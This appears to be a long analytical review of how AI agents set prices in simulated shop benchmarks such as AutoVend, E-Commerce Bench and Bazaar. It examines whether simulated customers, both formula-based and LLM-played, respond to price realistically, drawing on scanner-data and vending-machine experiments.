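The most natural pricing policy is to estimate the demand curve from past sales, charge the price that would be best if the estimate were right, and repeat. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) prove in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* that a seller who does this may never find the best price. Researchers call this failure incomplete learning.

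Sales of the drink fall by 0.45 of a can a day for each 10-cent price rise. Suppose a seller has always charged close to $2.50 and estimates a fall of only 0.22 of a can, which would make $2.50 the most profitable price. The seller charges $2.50 and sells 3.75 cans a day as expected, so it has no reason to change anything. It earns $6.38 a day instead of the $7.22 it could earn, a loss of about $300 over a year. More days at $2.50 won't correct the estimate, because they contain no information about sales at other prices.

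Den Boer and Zwart's solution forbids prices too close to the average of all prices charged so far. If the calculated best price falls in this interval, the seller must charge a price outside it. The interval shrinks slowly as data accumulate, so the experiments get smaller and the price approaches the best one. Regret grows only a little faster than √T. The proof assumes that the seller never runs out of stock and that the demand curve stays the same, and a simulated shop can break both assumptions.

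Competition also affects how a seller learns demand. *An Interactive Platform to Simulate Dynamic Pricing Competition on Online Marketplaces*, by Serth, Podlesny and colleagues, describes an earlier simulated market, built because testing automated pricing in a real shop is slow and can be costly. One of its sellers estimates its chance of a sale from its price rank, the number of competitors and the gap between its price and the cheapest offer, then charges the price that maximises expected short-term profit. Den Boer and Zwart warn about this policy, although rivals' price changes provide some of the variation that a lone seller would have to create. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), by contrast, each firm leaves rivals out of its estimates and fits a straight line to only its own prices and sales, and prices can end up above the competitive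 level.

### What agents do with their prices

Agents in E-Commerce Bench rarely run price tests. Fan and colleagues found that price changes made up 0.66 per cent of all tool calls, and nine of the 18 models made fewer than three such calls a year on average. One call can change many prices, so the number of calls isn't the number of new prices. But so few calls reveal very little of any product's demand curve, unless the model also varied its prices when it listed new stock.

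Leaving prices alone can be sensible in E-Commerce Bench, because the public reference price gives the agent a reasonable starting point and supplier costs matter more than fine price adjustments. Besbes and Zeevi point out that a seller who already knows the demand curve gains little from changing its price during the season. Price changes are useful mainly for learning the curve when the seller doesn't know it. In the categories with the quadratic price response, for example, the best price is well above the reference, and the agent can discover this directly only by charging more.

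The models seldom changed their prices, but they chose different price levels. In 26 of the 90 runs, prices were low enough overall to reduce the return rate below its natural level. GPT-5.6 Sol charged enough to add 4.46 percentage points to its return rate. It had the largest refund bill, ¥1.62 million, but still earned the most, so the higher prices may well have been worth it.

AutoVend measures pricing directly, and changing a price there is free. Shi and colleagues define the agent's pricing regret as the difference between the gross profit expected at its prices and the profit at prices found by a search. They hold the site, assortment and stock fixed, so the measure doesn't reflect how well the agent filled the machine.

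| Model | Pricing regret (CNY per machine per day) | Shelf space in use | Final net assets (thousand CNY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.32 | 32% | 103 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.45 | 61% | 148 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.29 | 42% | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.22 | 82% | 134 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.18 | 89% | 309 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has by far the worst pricing regret and by far the highest earnings. This is partly because bad prices can lose little profit on a machine with little stock. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and those days added nothing to its pricing regret.

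The best price in AutoVend also depends on stock, because raising every price loses a much smaller share of sales on a full shelf than on a sparse one. At a site with an elasticity of 2.4 and goods that cost 65 per cent of their suggested price, the best common price is about 22 per cent above the suggested one if the shelf's total attraction is a fifth of the weight on buying nothing. If the shelf is as attractive as the typical real one in Shi and colleagues' data, the best common price is about 80 per cent above the suggested one. An agent that kept the suggested prices would lose more than thirty times as much profit on the second shelf as on the first.

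GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore have priced at least as skilfully as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its machines were better stocked, so it had much more to gain from high prices, and it missed a large part of that gain. Its regret of 30.18 yuan per machine per day adds up to about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days, more than Claude Sonnet 5.5's entire final net assets. Because empty machines improve the pricing score, it can't rank the agents' commercial skill, but it does measure how much more GPT-6.1 Sol could have gained from the goods it had.

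An agent can learn some parts of demand without experimenting. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered the weekend peaks by keeping records, since weekdays and weekends came around without any action on its part. Price stays the same until the agent changes it, so the agent has to try different prices to learn how they affect demand. The human who missed the weekend pattern did experiment, but with products. Backlund and Petersson report that this person bought a wide variety of items to see what sold, and searched the web for past sales statistics.

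### Language models against pricing algorithms

Recent experiments have tested language models on pricing alone. In the simplest, a check in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, was the only seller of one product and didn't know the demand formula. It began by charging $1.33 to $1.50, then tried prices as high as $5.00. By period 224 of 300, which would be more than seven months at one price a day, it had settled at $1.82, within 1 per cent of the best price. Under the demand formula, a price of $1.50 earns about 20 per cent less than the best price, and almost nobody buys at $5.00.

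In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models compete with pricing algorithms. Two sellers offered an identical product, and customers bought from the cheaper one. Every 25 periods, the language model received a summary of its own results and set new probabilities for the prices it would charge. It faced four algorithms that learn from their own profits, including an upper-confidence-bound algorithm and Exp3, a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume stable demand. Against each algorithm, the model earned an average of 71 to 72 per cent of the sellers' combined profit over ten runs of 2,000 periods.

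It won mainly by undercutting opponents that were still exploring. When the bandit algorithms played one another, they took 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. At one price a day, even 100,000 periods is 274 years, so their long-run guarantees are of little use in a simulated business that lasts one year.

The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods against a language model that set a new price every period. Bichler and colleagues also imitated the summary-fed model's behaviour with a short set of rules. The model kept most of its previous mix of prices, favoured recently profitable ones and seldom tried higher ones. This works well against a slow rival who can be undercut, but a seller without competitors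 could miss a better price above its usual range.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task called Bazaar. For about 79 rounds, the seller offers each of 24 customers a product, choosing one of 125 versions and a price. Three rivals follow simple rules, raising their margins after a sale and lowering them after a loss. The customers' tastes are hidden, and half of them change without warning between rounds 31 and 40. Most models played ten times.

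| Seller | Profit | Offers won | Profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| EXP4, another bandit algorithm | $1,023 | 35.5% | $1.57 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

Thompson sampling beat six of the eleven models at their basic settings, but the best models earned about twice as much. The comparison favours the language models because they received the winning product and price after each sale, while the bandit algorithms used only the win-or-loss result. The models, the newest of which are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those in AutoVend.

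Ahmed and colleagues knew the formula for customers' tastes, so they could calculate the most profitable offer in every round. The best model earned only 32 per cent of that maximum profit. The researchers divided the shortfall into profit from customers the seller could have won but lost, and profit it gave up by charging too little to the customers it won. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 learned what customers wanted and cut its loss from missed customers from $7,703 to $1,570, but its loss from underpricing rose from $3,054 to $5,058.

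The ranking was different after the change in tastes. The best models recovered within 5 to 10 rounds, while Thompson sampling took about 30. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change but ended with win rates about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak. The models recorded the losses in their notes within a few rounds. But those that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting their offers based on it, much as a seller with the wrong demand curve keeps returning to the same price.

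## Whether formula customers behave like real ones

The formula for customer behavior determines the best price in a simulated market, so that price is only as realistic as the formula. Designers often say their simulators are based on real data, which can mean that the products come from real listings, that sales volumes match real records, or that customers respond to price changes as real buyers do.

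A test supports conclusions about an agent's pricing skill only if its simulated customers respond realistically to price. Suppose a simulator sells as many cans as a real machine does at the usual price of $2.00, but uses an elasticity of 3 at that price where real customers have 1.5. For a drink with straight-line demand and a wholesale cost of $0.80, an agent that charged the real market's best price of $2.07 would earn 13 per cent less than the maximum profit possible in the simulator. The simulator could still test whether an agent can find a hidden best price by experimenting, but it would penalise an agent for setting prices based on how real customers behave.

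| Environment | Products | Sales volumes | Response to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Real names | Invented by GPT-4o | Invented by GPT-4o |
| E-Commerce Bench | Platform listings | Platform sales ranges | Synthesised from platform logs |
| RetailBench | Grocery records | Estimated from grocery records | Estimated from grocery records |
| AutoVend | Vending records | Vending records, tested on later weeks | Chosen by the designers |

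Backlund and Petersson don't describe checking GPT-4o's numbers against real sales. That gap matters less in a test of long-term coherence than it would in a test of pricing. In E-Commerce Bench, the return rates and holiday calendar come directly from the platform, but Fan and colleagues set the demand parameters by hand, guided by an analysis of the platform's logs.

RetailBench's price sensitivity comes from real records, but Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test for agents, not a way to forecast a real store's finances. They score an agent's pricing by how close it comes to an optimum estimated from historical profits, so errors in the estimated price sensitivity could affect that score.

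### AutoVend's test on later sales

Shi and colleagues tested AutoVend's customers against sales they had not used to set the formula. They started with six months of orders from 99 machines. They measured a product's popularity by dividing its sales by its exposure, which counts the days it was on offer and gives more weight to busy machines. This keeps a product from looking popular just because it was in a busy machine. Then, for each machine, they scaled demand so that a typical shelf sells that machine's real daily average.

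To test the simulator, they recalculated these numbers using only records from before an eight-week period. They then reconstructed what 67 machines had on their shelves each day of that period, ran the simulator on those shelves 100 times, and compared its sales with the real ones.

| Measure | AutoVend | Simpler forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Error in total volume | 0.7% | Not given |
| Weekly error per machine | 0.473 | 0.561 and 0.606 |
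| Error in product mix | 0.153 | 0.206 |
| Rank correlation of products within a machine | 0.577 | Not given |

The total is so accurate partly because errors for individual machines cancel out. The weekly error adds up the misses for every machine and week and divides them by total sales, so the prediction for a machine that sells 84 items a week would typically be off by about 40. A naive forecast, which assumes that each machine keeps its earlier sales level, has an error of 0.606. Using each machine's average over the previous four weeks reduces this to 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because sales vary from day to day. With the variation that Shi and colleagues estimated, even a forecast based on the true average of the machine selling 84 items a week would miss by almost a quarter.

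The product-mix error of 0.153 means that about 15 per cent of simulated sales would have to move to another subcategory to match the real mix. The error rises to 0.238 if the simulator treats all products as equally popular, so the popularity estimates bring the simulated mix closer to the real one. The rank correlation for sales of products within a machine is 0.577, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no better than chance. The simulator usually separates strong sellers from weak ones but gets many positions wrong.

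These results don't show whether the formula's response to price is realistic. The test set every product at its reference price, where the price term in AutoVend's formula equals 1 whatever the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.3 or 10 would have given the same results as the 2.4 to 3.5 that the designers chose. Shi and colleagues state that the responses to price and weather are "unvalidated by design".

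One part of AutoVend's price response comes from data. In the vending records, making a machine's shelf 1 per cent more attractive raised its daily sales by about 0.318 per cent, and Shi and colleagues used this estimate to set the weight on buying nothing. Since higher prices make a shelf less attractive, a 1 per cent rise in every price on a typical shelf cuts the machine's sales by 0.318 times the assumed elasticity, or roughly 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. The 0.318 estimate comes from shelves that an operator chose to fill or leave sparse, not from an experiment.

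### Matching purchases in RetailSynth

A closer match to real purchases would not solve this problem. *RetailSynth* (Xia, Arian and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator from the consultancy Bain & Company for testing pricing and recommendation algorithms. Each simulated customer decides whether to visit the shop, which categories to buy from, which product to choose and how many to buy. The researchers adjusted the simulator so that its customers' purchases resembled a year of grocery purchases by more than two thousand real households.

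The researchers compared simulated and real distributions with a score that equals 1 when the two are identical, and all four decisions scored above 0.82. But the price sensitivities came from distributions the researchers chose. They checked that these sensitivities varied among customers and agreed with economic theory, but did not check whether they matched the results of price experiments.

When a customer seldom chooses a product, Xia and colleagues' equations give that choice an average price elasticity of about 10 to 16, depending on how price-sensitive the customer's group is. A 10 per cent price rise would make the customer at least 60 per cent less likely to choose the product. Some shoppers may switch between near-identical products that readily, but the good match to overall purchases is little evidence that they do.

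RetailSynth is useful for testing methods that estimate how price affects demand. It gives each product an unobserved quality, such as a strong brand, that raises both its price and its demand. Researchers set the true effect of price themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers it from the simulated records. With real records, they usually have no known effect to compare the estimate with.

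### Why sales records mislead about price

Shops often set prices for reasons connected with demand. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 10 per cent in the week before a holiday, when demand would have risen by 20 per cent anyway. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the discount adds 5 per cent, and the combined rise in sales is 26 per cent. Anyone who compared that week with the previous one without allowing for the holiday would estimate an elasticity of 2.6.

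The same problem might explain why discounts reduce sales under E-Commerce Bench's odd quadratic demand curve, though Fan and colleagues don't suggest this. If merchants on the platform mostly discounted products that were already selling badly, its logs would show low prices alongside low sales, and a designer who fitted a curve to those logs could easily conclude that discounts put buyers off.

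### A grocery chain that changed prices at random

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, measured how large this error can be. They worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products, including pasta, cheese, sweets and tissues. The experiment ran for 35 weeks in 82 shops, while another 34 priced as usual. Most of the changes raised or lowered prices by 2 to 20 per cent.

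The researchers estimated elasticities in both groups before and during the experiment. Only the test shops during the experiment had random prices.

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Test shops | 2.05 | 0.34 |
| Control shops | 1.63 | 1.97 |

The estimated elasticity was about 2 using the chain's ordinary prices and about one-third using the random prices. Bray and colleagues could not close this gap by allowing for promotions, leaving out temporary discounts, measuring the response over three months, or isolating price changes linked to wholesale costs or to prices elsewhere in the chain.

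The two estimates lead to opposite decisions about whether to raise or cut the price of the $2.00 drink. With straight-line demand, the best price is $1.90 if the elasticity is 2 and $4.34 if it is 0.34. An agent that charged $4.34 in a simulator built on the first estimate would sell nothing, and one that charged $1.90 in a simulator built on the second would earn about half the possible profit. The experiment is weak evidence about doubling a price, but the estimates would lead to opposite decisions even about a small increase.

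RetailBench could have the same problem, to the extent that price changes in the Dominick's records were ordinary commercial decisions. AutoVend's chosen elasticities are higher than both grocery estimates, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Bray and colleagues count all flavours that share a price as one product. A single flavour should have a higher elasticity, because customers can switch to another if only that one gets more expensive.

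### Whether the experiment measured the right thing

The low experimental figure is disputed. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, from The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates research in public, contains two reviews of a 2026 version of the study. One reviewer, Lars Roemheld, argues that an elasticity of 0.34 implies implausibly high profits. If the chain raised its prices by 20 per cent, it would sell only 7 per cent fewer units and its revenue would rise by 12 per cent. Its net profit margin could then reach 13 to 15 per cent, whereas a comparable grocer earns 2 to 3 per cent.

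Roemheld suggests several reasons why the experiment might understate how strongly customers respond to price. Staff may have overridden prices that looked wrong, or products may have sold out when they were cheap. Customers may not have noticed the changes, because 93 per cent of the chain's ordinary price changes were temporary reductions, which shops usually advertise. The random rises and cuts also roughly cancelled out, so the cost of a full basket may hardly have changed.

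The second reviewer, who is anonymous, thinks the gap may come partly from assuming that elasticity is the same at every price. The experiment moved prices to new levels, where the true elasticity could differ. The reviewer doubts that this explains the whole gap. According to The Unjournal, Bray and colleagues replied to each point and revised the paper substantially. They also softened "cannot" in the title to "does not".

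Roemheld's profit calculation and the experiment can both be right, because they concern different price changes. A shopper may ignore a higher price on one jar of pasta sauce but leave a supermarket where everything costs 20 per cent more. AutoVend's customers do the reverse. They mostly stop buying a single product when its price doubles, but tolerate a doubling of every price on a full shelf. People in a factory with one vending machine have fewer alternatives than supermarket shoppers, so AutoVend's pattern could be right for some sites, but its designers have no price experiment to show that it is.

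### Removing Snickers from real machines

The experimental evidence on vending machines is about products, not prices. For *Effects of Product Availability* (2010), Conlon and Mortimer worked with an operator of snack machines in Chicago office buildings. To see whether customers would buy something else or buy nothing, they ran eight experiments in which they removed one or two popular products from 60 machines for about two and a half to three weeks.

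The machines normally sold 323 Snickers bars a week, about 5.5 per cent of all sales. When Snickers was removed, total sales fell by only 0.1 per cent compared with similar weeks. That figure probably overstates how willing customers were to switch, because sales of the five products that gained most rose by more than Snickers sales fell, which suggests that demand was unusually high. Conlon and Mortimer also used a demand model to simulate removing Snickers with everything else unchanged. In that simulation, 250 of the 323 buyers bought another product and 73 bought nothing.

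Vending-Bench's published formula doesn't let customers switch to another product, so an agent that stopped selling Snickers would lose all the Snickers buyers. AutoVend's equations are closer to the experiment. Under them, if a typical machine stopped selling a product with Snickers' share, about a third of that product's buyers would leave, or closer to half if its slots stayed empty.

AutoVend is less accurate about what the remaining customers buy. Its formula would raise sales of every other product by the same amount, about 4 per cent. In the real machines, sales of Twix rose by 58 per cent and Peanut M&Ms by 33 per cent, while Doritos fell by 6 per cent. An agent that learned from AutoVend would underestimate how much two similar chocolate bars compete, and so overestimate how much it would lose by stocking only one of them.

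Separating products into categories, as RetailBench does, helps only partly. When Conlon and Mortimer tried a model with categories, it predicted increases of 8 to 17 per cent for the other sweets and chocolate, still far too low for Twix and Peanut M&Ms. Salted peanuts gained customers when either Snickers or Doritos disappeared, but Snickers and Doritos didn't replace each other, so no single category for peanuts fits both results.

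Ordinary sales records can mislead about substitution too. Snickers and Twix were almost always in stock together, so the records rarely showed what customers did when one was missing. When Conlon and Mortimer left out data from the weeks of their experiments, their estimate of how much customers differ in their taste for sugar fell by almost half.

The researchers couldn't run a similar experiment on prices because changing them was too difficult in practice. Products in the same category at the same site also had almost identical prices. Records from machines like these therefore contain very little information about price elasticity, however many sales they cover.

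### Selling out on purpose

Most vending machines don't record attempts to buy a sold-out product. Casas, Martinez-Jerez and Perrone (2025), in *Demand Steering Through the Smokescreen of Stockouts*, studied cigarette machines that do. Customers can't see the stock, so they learn that a brand has run out only when they press its button. In a sample of 261 machines in a European city, the average machine sold about 16 packs and recorded about four failed attempts a day. At least one brand was out of stock on 57 per cent of days.

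For most brands, between half and all of the lost sales went to other brands in the same machine. For two brands the share was less than 40 per cent, and one of these was the only main brand made from black tobacco.

Substitution gives the operator a reason to let some products run out. Casas and colleagues found that, among brands with equal demand, those with lower margins were out of stock more often. Stockouts were also less common where customers could buy cigarettes elsewhere nearby. The researchers conclude that some operators deliberately let low-margin brands run out so that customers buy more profitable ones. The Snickers experiment also suggests that this can raise profit. The operator earned only 21 cents on each bar, and its weekly profit rose by $2.60 without the bars, though a change that small could easily be chance.

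Whether this strategy works in a simulator depends on how it handles sold-out products. In Vending-Bench, where nobody switches, an agent gains nothing by letting a low-margin drink run out. In AutoVend, customers who want a product after it sells out are lost for that day. If the product is still missing the next morning, its attraction is set to zero and about two-thirds of its buyers switch, or fewer if its slots stay empty. An agent can therefore raise its profit by replacing a low-margin product with more of the others if their average margin per item is at least one and a half times as high. RetailSynth can't test such stocking decisions because its products never run out.

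## Customers played by language models

A designer can use a language model to simulate customers instead of choosing an elasticity. The model is given a persona (a short description of an imaginary shopper), a product and a price, and outputs whether that shopper would buy. Repeating this many times at several prices gives the share of shoppers who buy at each price, and these shares form a demand curve. The response to price then comes from what the model learned in training, not from a number in the simulator.

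*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to simulate H&M customers. One prompt instructs the model to act as a customer aged 25 to 34 who buys mostly trousers and usually pays between $18.98 and $22.93. It then describes a pair of skinny jeans and asks for the probability that the customer would buy them at each of ten prices from $11.99 to $19.99. Averaging the answers over many personas gives an estimate of demand for the jeans.

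The argument for using language models as customers is that they have learned how people buy, and that a persona makes a model act like the intended kind of buyer. If so, the models' average answer should match that of real customers, and should change as theirs does when the price changes. A realistic response to price matters most for a simulated shop, but it has the weakest support.

### Ratings, choices and free text

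The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to buy a product, on a scale from 1 (definitely would not) to 5 (definitely would). *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 57 surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had answered. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single number, it usually chose 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5.

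The answers improved when GPT-4o wrote a sentence or two about whether it would buy. In one version, a second copy of the model turned this text into a rating. In another, a program compared the text with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and gave the highest probabilities to the statements closest in meaning.

| Method | Similarity to the spread of human ratings | Share of attainable correlation |
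|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 80% |
| Free text, rated by the model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, compared with statements | 0.88 | 90% |

The similarity score is 1 when the simulated and human ratings have the same distribution. The last column is the correlation between the products' average simulated and human ratings, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human panel, because no simulation can be expected to agree with people better than they agree with each other. By this measure, direct ratings put the products in roughly the right order, even though the ratings themselves were badly wrong.

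This is good evidence for ranking new products but weaker evidence about sales, because the people surveyed only stated an intention to buy. Two authors work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products.

Choosing between products is closer to shopping than stating a price is. In Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), *Using LLMs for Market Research*, GPT chose between two products with different prices and features, or bought neither. The researchers repeated this for many combinations and fitted a choice model, which gives each feature and each dollar a weight. In a pilot study on toothpaste, fluoride added 1.647 to a product's appeal and each extra dollar subtracted 0.484, so fluoride was worth 1.647 ÷ 0.484, or about $3.40. Because GPT doesn't have to state a price, it is less likely to repeat list prices from its training data.

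A simulated customer's choice can also depend on how the options are labelled. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed models photographs of shelves in which the labelled products had been painted grey. Qwen3.8-Flash, an Alibaba model, still chose the first letter 45.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 9 per cent expected if it chose evenly among the options. A correction for letter and position reduced this to 13.9 per cent. Without such a correction, a product in a simulated shop could sell more because it is labelled option A.

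### Human behaviour in the training data

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) made the best-known case for using language models to simulate people in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Models learn from a vast amount of text in which people discuss what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise, and from published research on how people behave.

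In one experiment, Horton and colleagues repeated a well-known survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 per cent of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers put the question to GPT-4 with six political outlooks and four new prices from $16 to $100. GPT-4 rated larger increases more harshly, and its ratings were more lenient with conservative and libertarian personas than with socialist ones.

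GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of the original survey, so the researchers also translated the question and replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and the pattern held. But in about half of the 24 combinations of political outlook and price, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. Real customers with the same politics don't all agree, and a demand curve built from identical customers would fall in steps. Horton and colleagues recommend these simulations mainly for trying out ideas before testing them on people. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

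Personas affect the answers, though not always as intended. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the spread of ratings became slightly more realistic. But the share of attainable correlation fell from 92 to 50 per cent, because the model rated nearly everything highly. Brand and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT reproduce differences between groups of customers, such as men and women or rich and poor, but none worked.

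### Paying for fluoride

Customers simulated by GPT were willing to pay $3.40 for fluoride, close to the $3.27 that an earlier study found for real customers. The figures for deodorant without aluminium were further apart, at $0.91 for GPT and $1.97 for people.

GPT's value for fluoride no longer matched people's in a larger study by Brand and colleagues, which used the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and added strawberry and cinnamon flavours to the choices. GPT's answers put the value of fluoride at $8.20, compared with $2.60 for a new sample of 300 people. With the pilot's simpler prompt, the same model's figure had been $4.42. The researchers think the extra features and brand comparisons changed GPT's answers, though they hardly affected people's.

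GPT did better on laptops, where its simulated customers valued storage and memory at 64 to 90 per cent of the human figures. It did worse on features that didn't exist yet. The simulated customers would have paid extra for pancake-flavoured toothpaste, which real people disliked, and they valued a projector built into a laptop at almost three times the human figure.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on specific examples, helped with new features. After training on people's choices among ordinary toothpastes, GPT gave more realistic answers about the unusual flavours. But training on laptop choices didn't improve its answers about tablets. Brand and colleagues therefore see GPT as a way to narrow down ideas before asking people, not as a replacement for them.

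### What else changes with the price

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, raise a more basic objection. In a real experiment, changing the price doesn't change the customer or the rest of the shop. Only the prompt defines a simulated customer, so the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and may do so differently at each price.

The researchers chose 40 grocery products and 11 prices for each, from zero to double the normal price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times whether a customer would buy. They also asked about 1,000 people the same question at random prices. People bought less as the price rose. The purchases simulated by GPT-4o mini first increased with the price and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero.

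To find out why, they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in other details of the scene. When the price was higher, its answers also had the customer paying more last time, the competing product costing more, and the product being further from its expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since a shop with one expensive product usually has others. But they mean that the model's answers at different prices describe different shops.

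Suppose a 10 per cent price rise would cut a drink's sales by 20 per cent if rival drinks stayed the same price, and a 5 per cent rise in rivals' prices would raise the drink's sales by 7.5 per cent. If the language model responds as if rivals had also raised their prices by 5 per cent, sales fall by only 14 per cent, and the simulation gives an elasticity of 1.4 instead of 2. Ordinary sales records are misleading for the same reason, because rivals' prices can change at the same time, and language models learn mostly from text about ordinary prices.

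Adding the missing details about the customer to the prompt helped somewhat, but adding the price of a rival product created a new problem. Simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a weaker version of this pattern in a simulated market for nappies, where a rival brand cost 30 cents. Choices hardly varied when Pampers was priced below that, and its share mostly fell at higher prices, with odd increases at 35 and 40 cents. An agent selling to customers like the Coca-Cola buyers would only have to match its rival's price to make the sale.

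Adding still more detail about each customer eventually makes the simulation less accurate. Gui and Toubia tested this with data from a panel built for digital twins, which are simulated copies of particular people based on their own survey answers. They started with 14 demographic facts and added others, such as attitudes to risk and personality traits, to reach 30. The error first fell and then rose, perhaps because the model's output was influenced by facts that shoppers ignore. They also cite a study by Toubia and colleagues in which simulated people predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the effects found in 11 experiments.

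Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that it is predicting answers in an experiment and that the price is random. The table gives the average gap between the simulated and real shares of buyers, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| GPT-4o mini | Experiment not mentioned | Experiment explained |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on human survey answers | 0.134 | 0.113 |

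An error of 0.532 is very bad, since guessing that half of customers would buy, whatever the product or price, could never be off by more than 0.5. Explaining the experiment improved every model they tested, up to GPT-4.1, but some by as little as 1 per cent. Fine-tuning helped much more, and still worked for types of product left out of the training. For this kind of fine-tuning, a designer would need a price experiment on real people, and could use the same data to fit a formula instead. Fine-tuning on sales records, as in *MALLES* (2026), needs no experiment, but the model may then learn the misleading elasticities that Bray and colleagues found in such records.

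More recent models have a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash on opinion surveys and on conversations about books and films. They asked simulated people about traits the experiment couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship, and the answers often differed between the two versions of an experiment. The same check would work for prices. If 30 per cent of simulated customers say they have a high income when a drink costs $2, and 45 per cent do when it costs $4, changing the price has also changed the mix of customers.

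Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by fixing more of each person's attributes in advance. Answers to questions closely related to the experiment helped most. Adding region, income, education and marital status, the kinds of details designers usually put in a persona, made some models worse.

### Simulated shoppers and real receipts

Kim and colleagues checked simulated shoppers against real purchases instead of survey answers. Three recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, shopped from pictures of supermarket shelves in a simulated store called TwinStore. Each shopper's persona described a real American household and its purchases over 39 weeks. The researchers compared the simulated baskets with what the household bought over the next 14 weeks.

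On average, a category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1 per cent of the household's later trips, close to the 28.8 per cent for a category from one of the household's own earlier trips. However, the prompt had suggested categories based on how often the household bought them, and a program that only drew items at those rates matched the overall mix of categories about as well.

The models helped more when they had less information. In another test, the personas contained average purchase rates for the household's age group and a description of its income, children and size. Differences between simulated groups correlated with the real differences at 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.13 for a statistical model trained on 383 other households. For a Taiwanese supermarket, simulated shoppers who lived far away bought 1.30 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, compared with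 1.33 times for real shoppers. These results are better than those Brand and colleagues got with much older models, though a correlation of 0.3 is still weak.

When half of the products changed price by 20 per cent, the simulated elasticity was 1.09. Kim and colleagues consider this realistic because published estimates run from 0.70 for Walmart products to an average of 2.62 across many studies. That range is too wide to use for setting prices. For the $2.00 drink with straight-line demand, an elasticity of 0.70 gives a best price of $2.83, while 2.62 gives $1.78. Bray and colleagues' random price changes produced an elasticity of 0.34, which is below that range.

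*TwinStore* (2026), which describes the underlying platform, reports elasticities of 0.78 to 1.60 and evaluates them against the same range. It also tests whether a program can tell a real receipt from a simulated one. The program was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time before the designers calibrated the simulator and 56 to 62 per cent afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As with AutoVend's test on later sales, realistic receipts at ordinary prices don't show how customers would respond to new prices.

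### RetailSim: a sale from pitch to review

*What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes RetailSim, a simulation in which language models play both the sellers and the buyers of products from Amazon listings. The seller writes a sales pitch, and the buyer asks questions and then decides whether to purchase. Some buyers later complain about a late or damaged delivery, and all who purchased write a review. Each buyer is male or female, picky or easygoing, sensitive or indifferent to price, and rational or emotional.

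The researchers paid people to rate 1,440 pieces of simulated text and to compare pairs of buyers or sellers with opposite traits. The raters nearly always recognised the intended trait. This confirms that the models followed their instructions, but not that a simulated easygoing buyer buys as often as a real one.

Next, they looked for patterns that economists have found in real shops, beginning with the effect of price:

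| Price compared with original | −10% | −5% | Same | +5% | +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who purchased | 64.8% | 61.7% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.6% |

Purchases fall as the price rises, as expected, but the simulated customers respond more to discounts than to price rises. A 10 per cent discount raises purchases by about 12 per cent, while a 10 per cent price rise cuts them by only 2 per cent. An agent selling to these customers could raise its prices by 10 per cent and take in almost 8 per cent more money.

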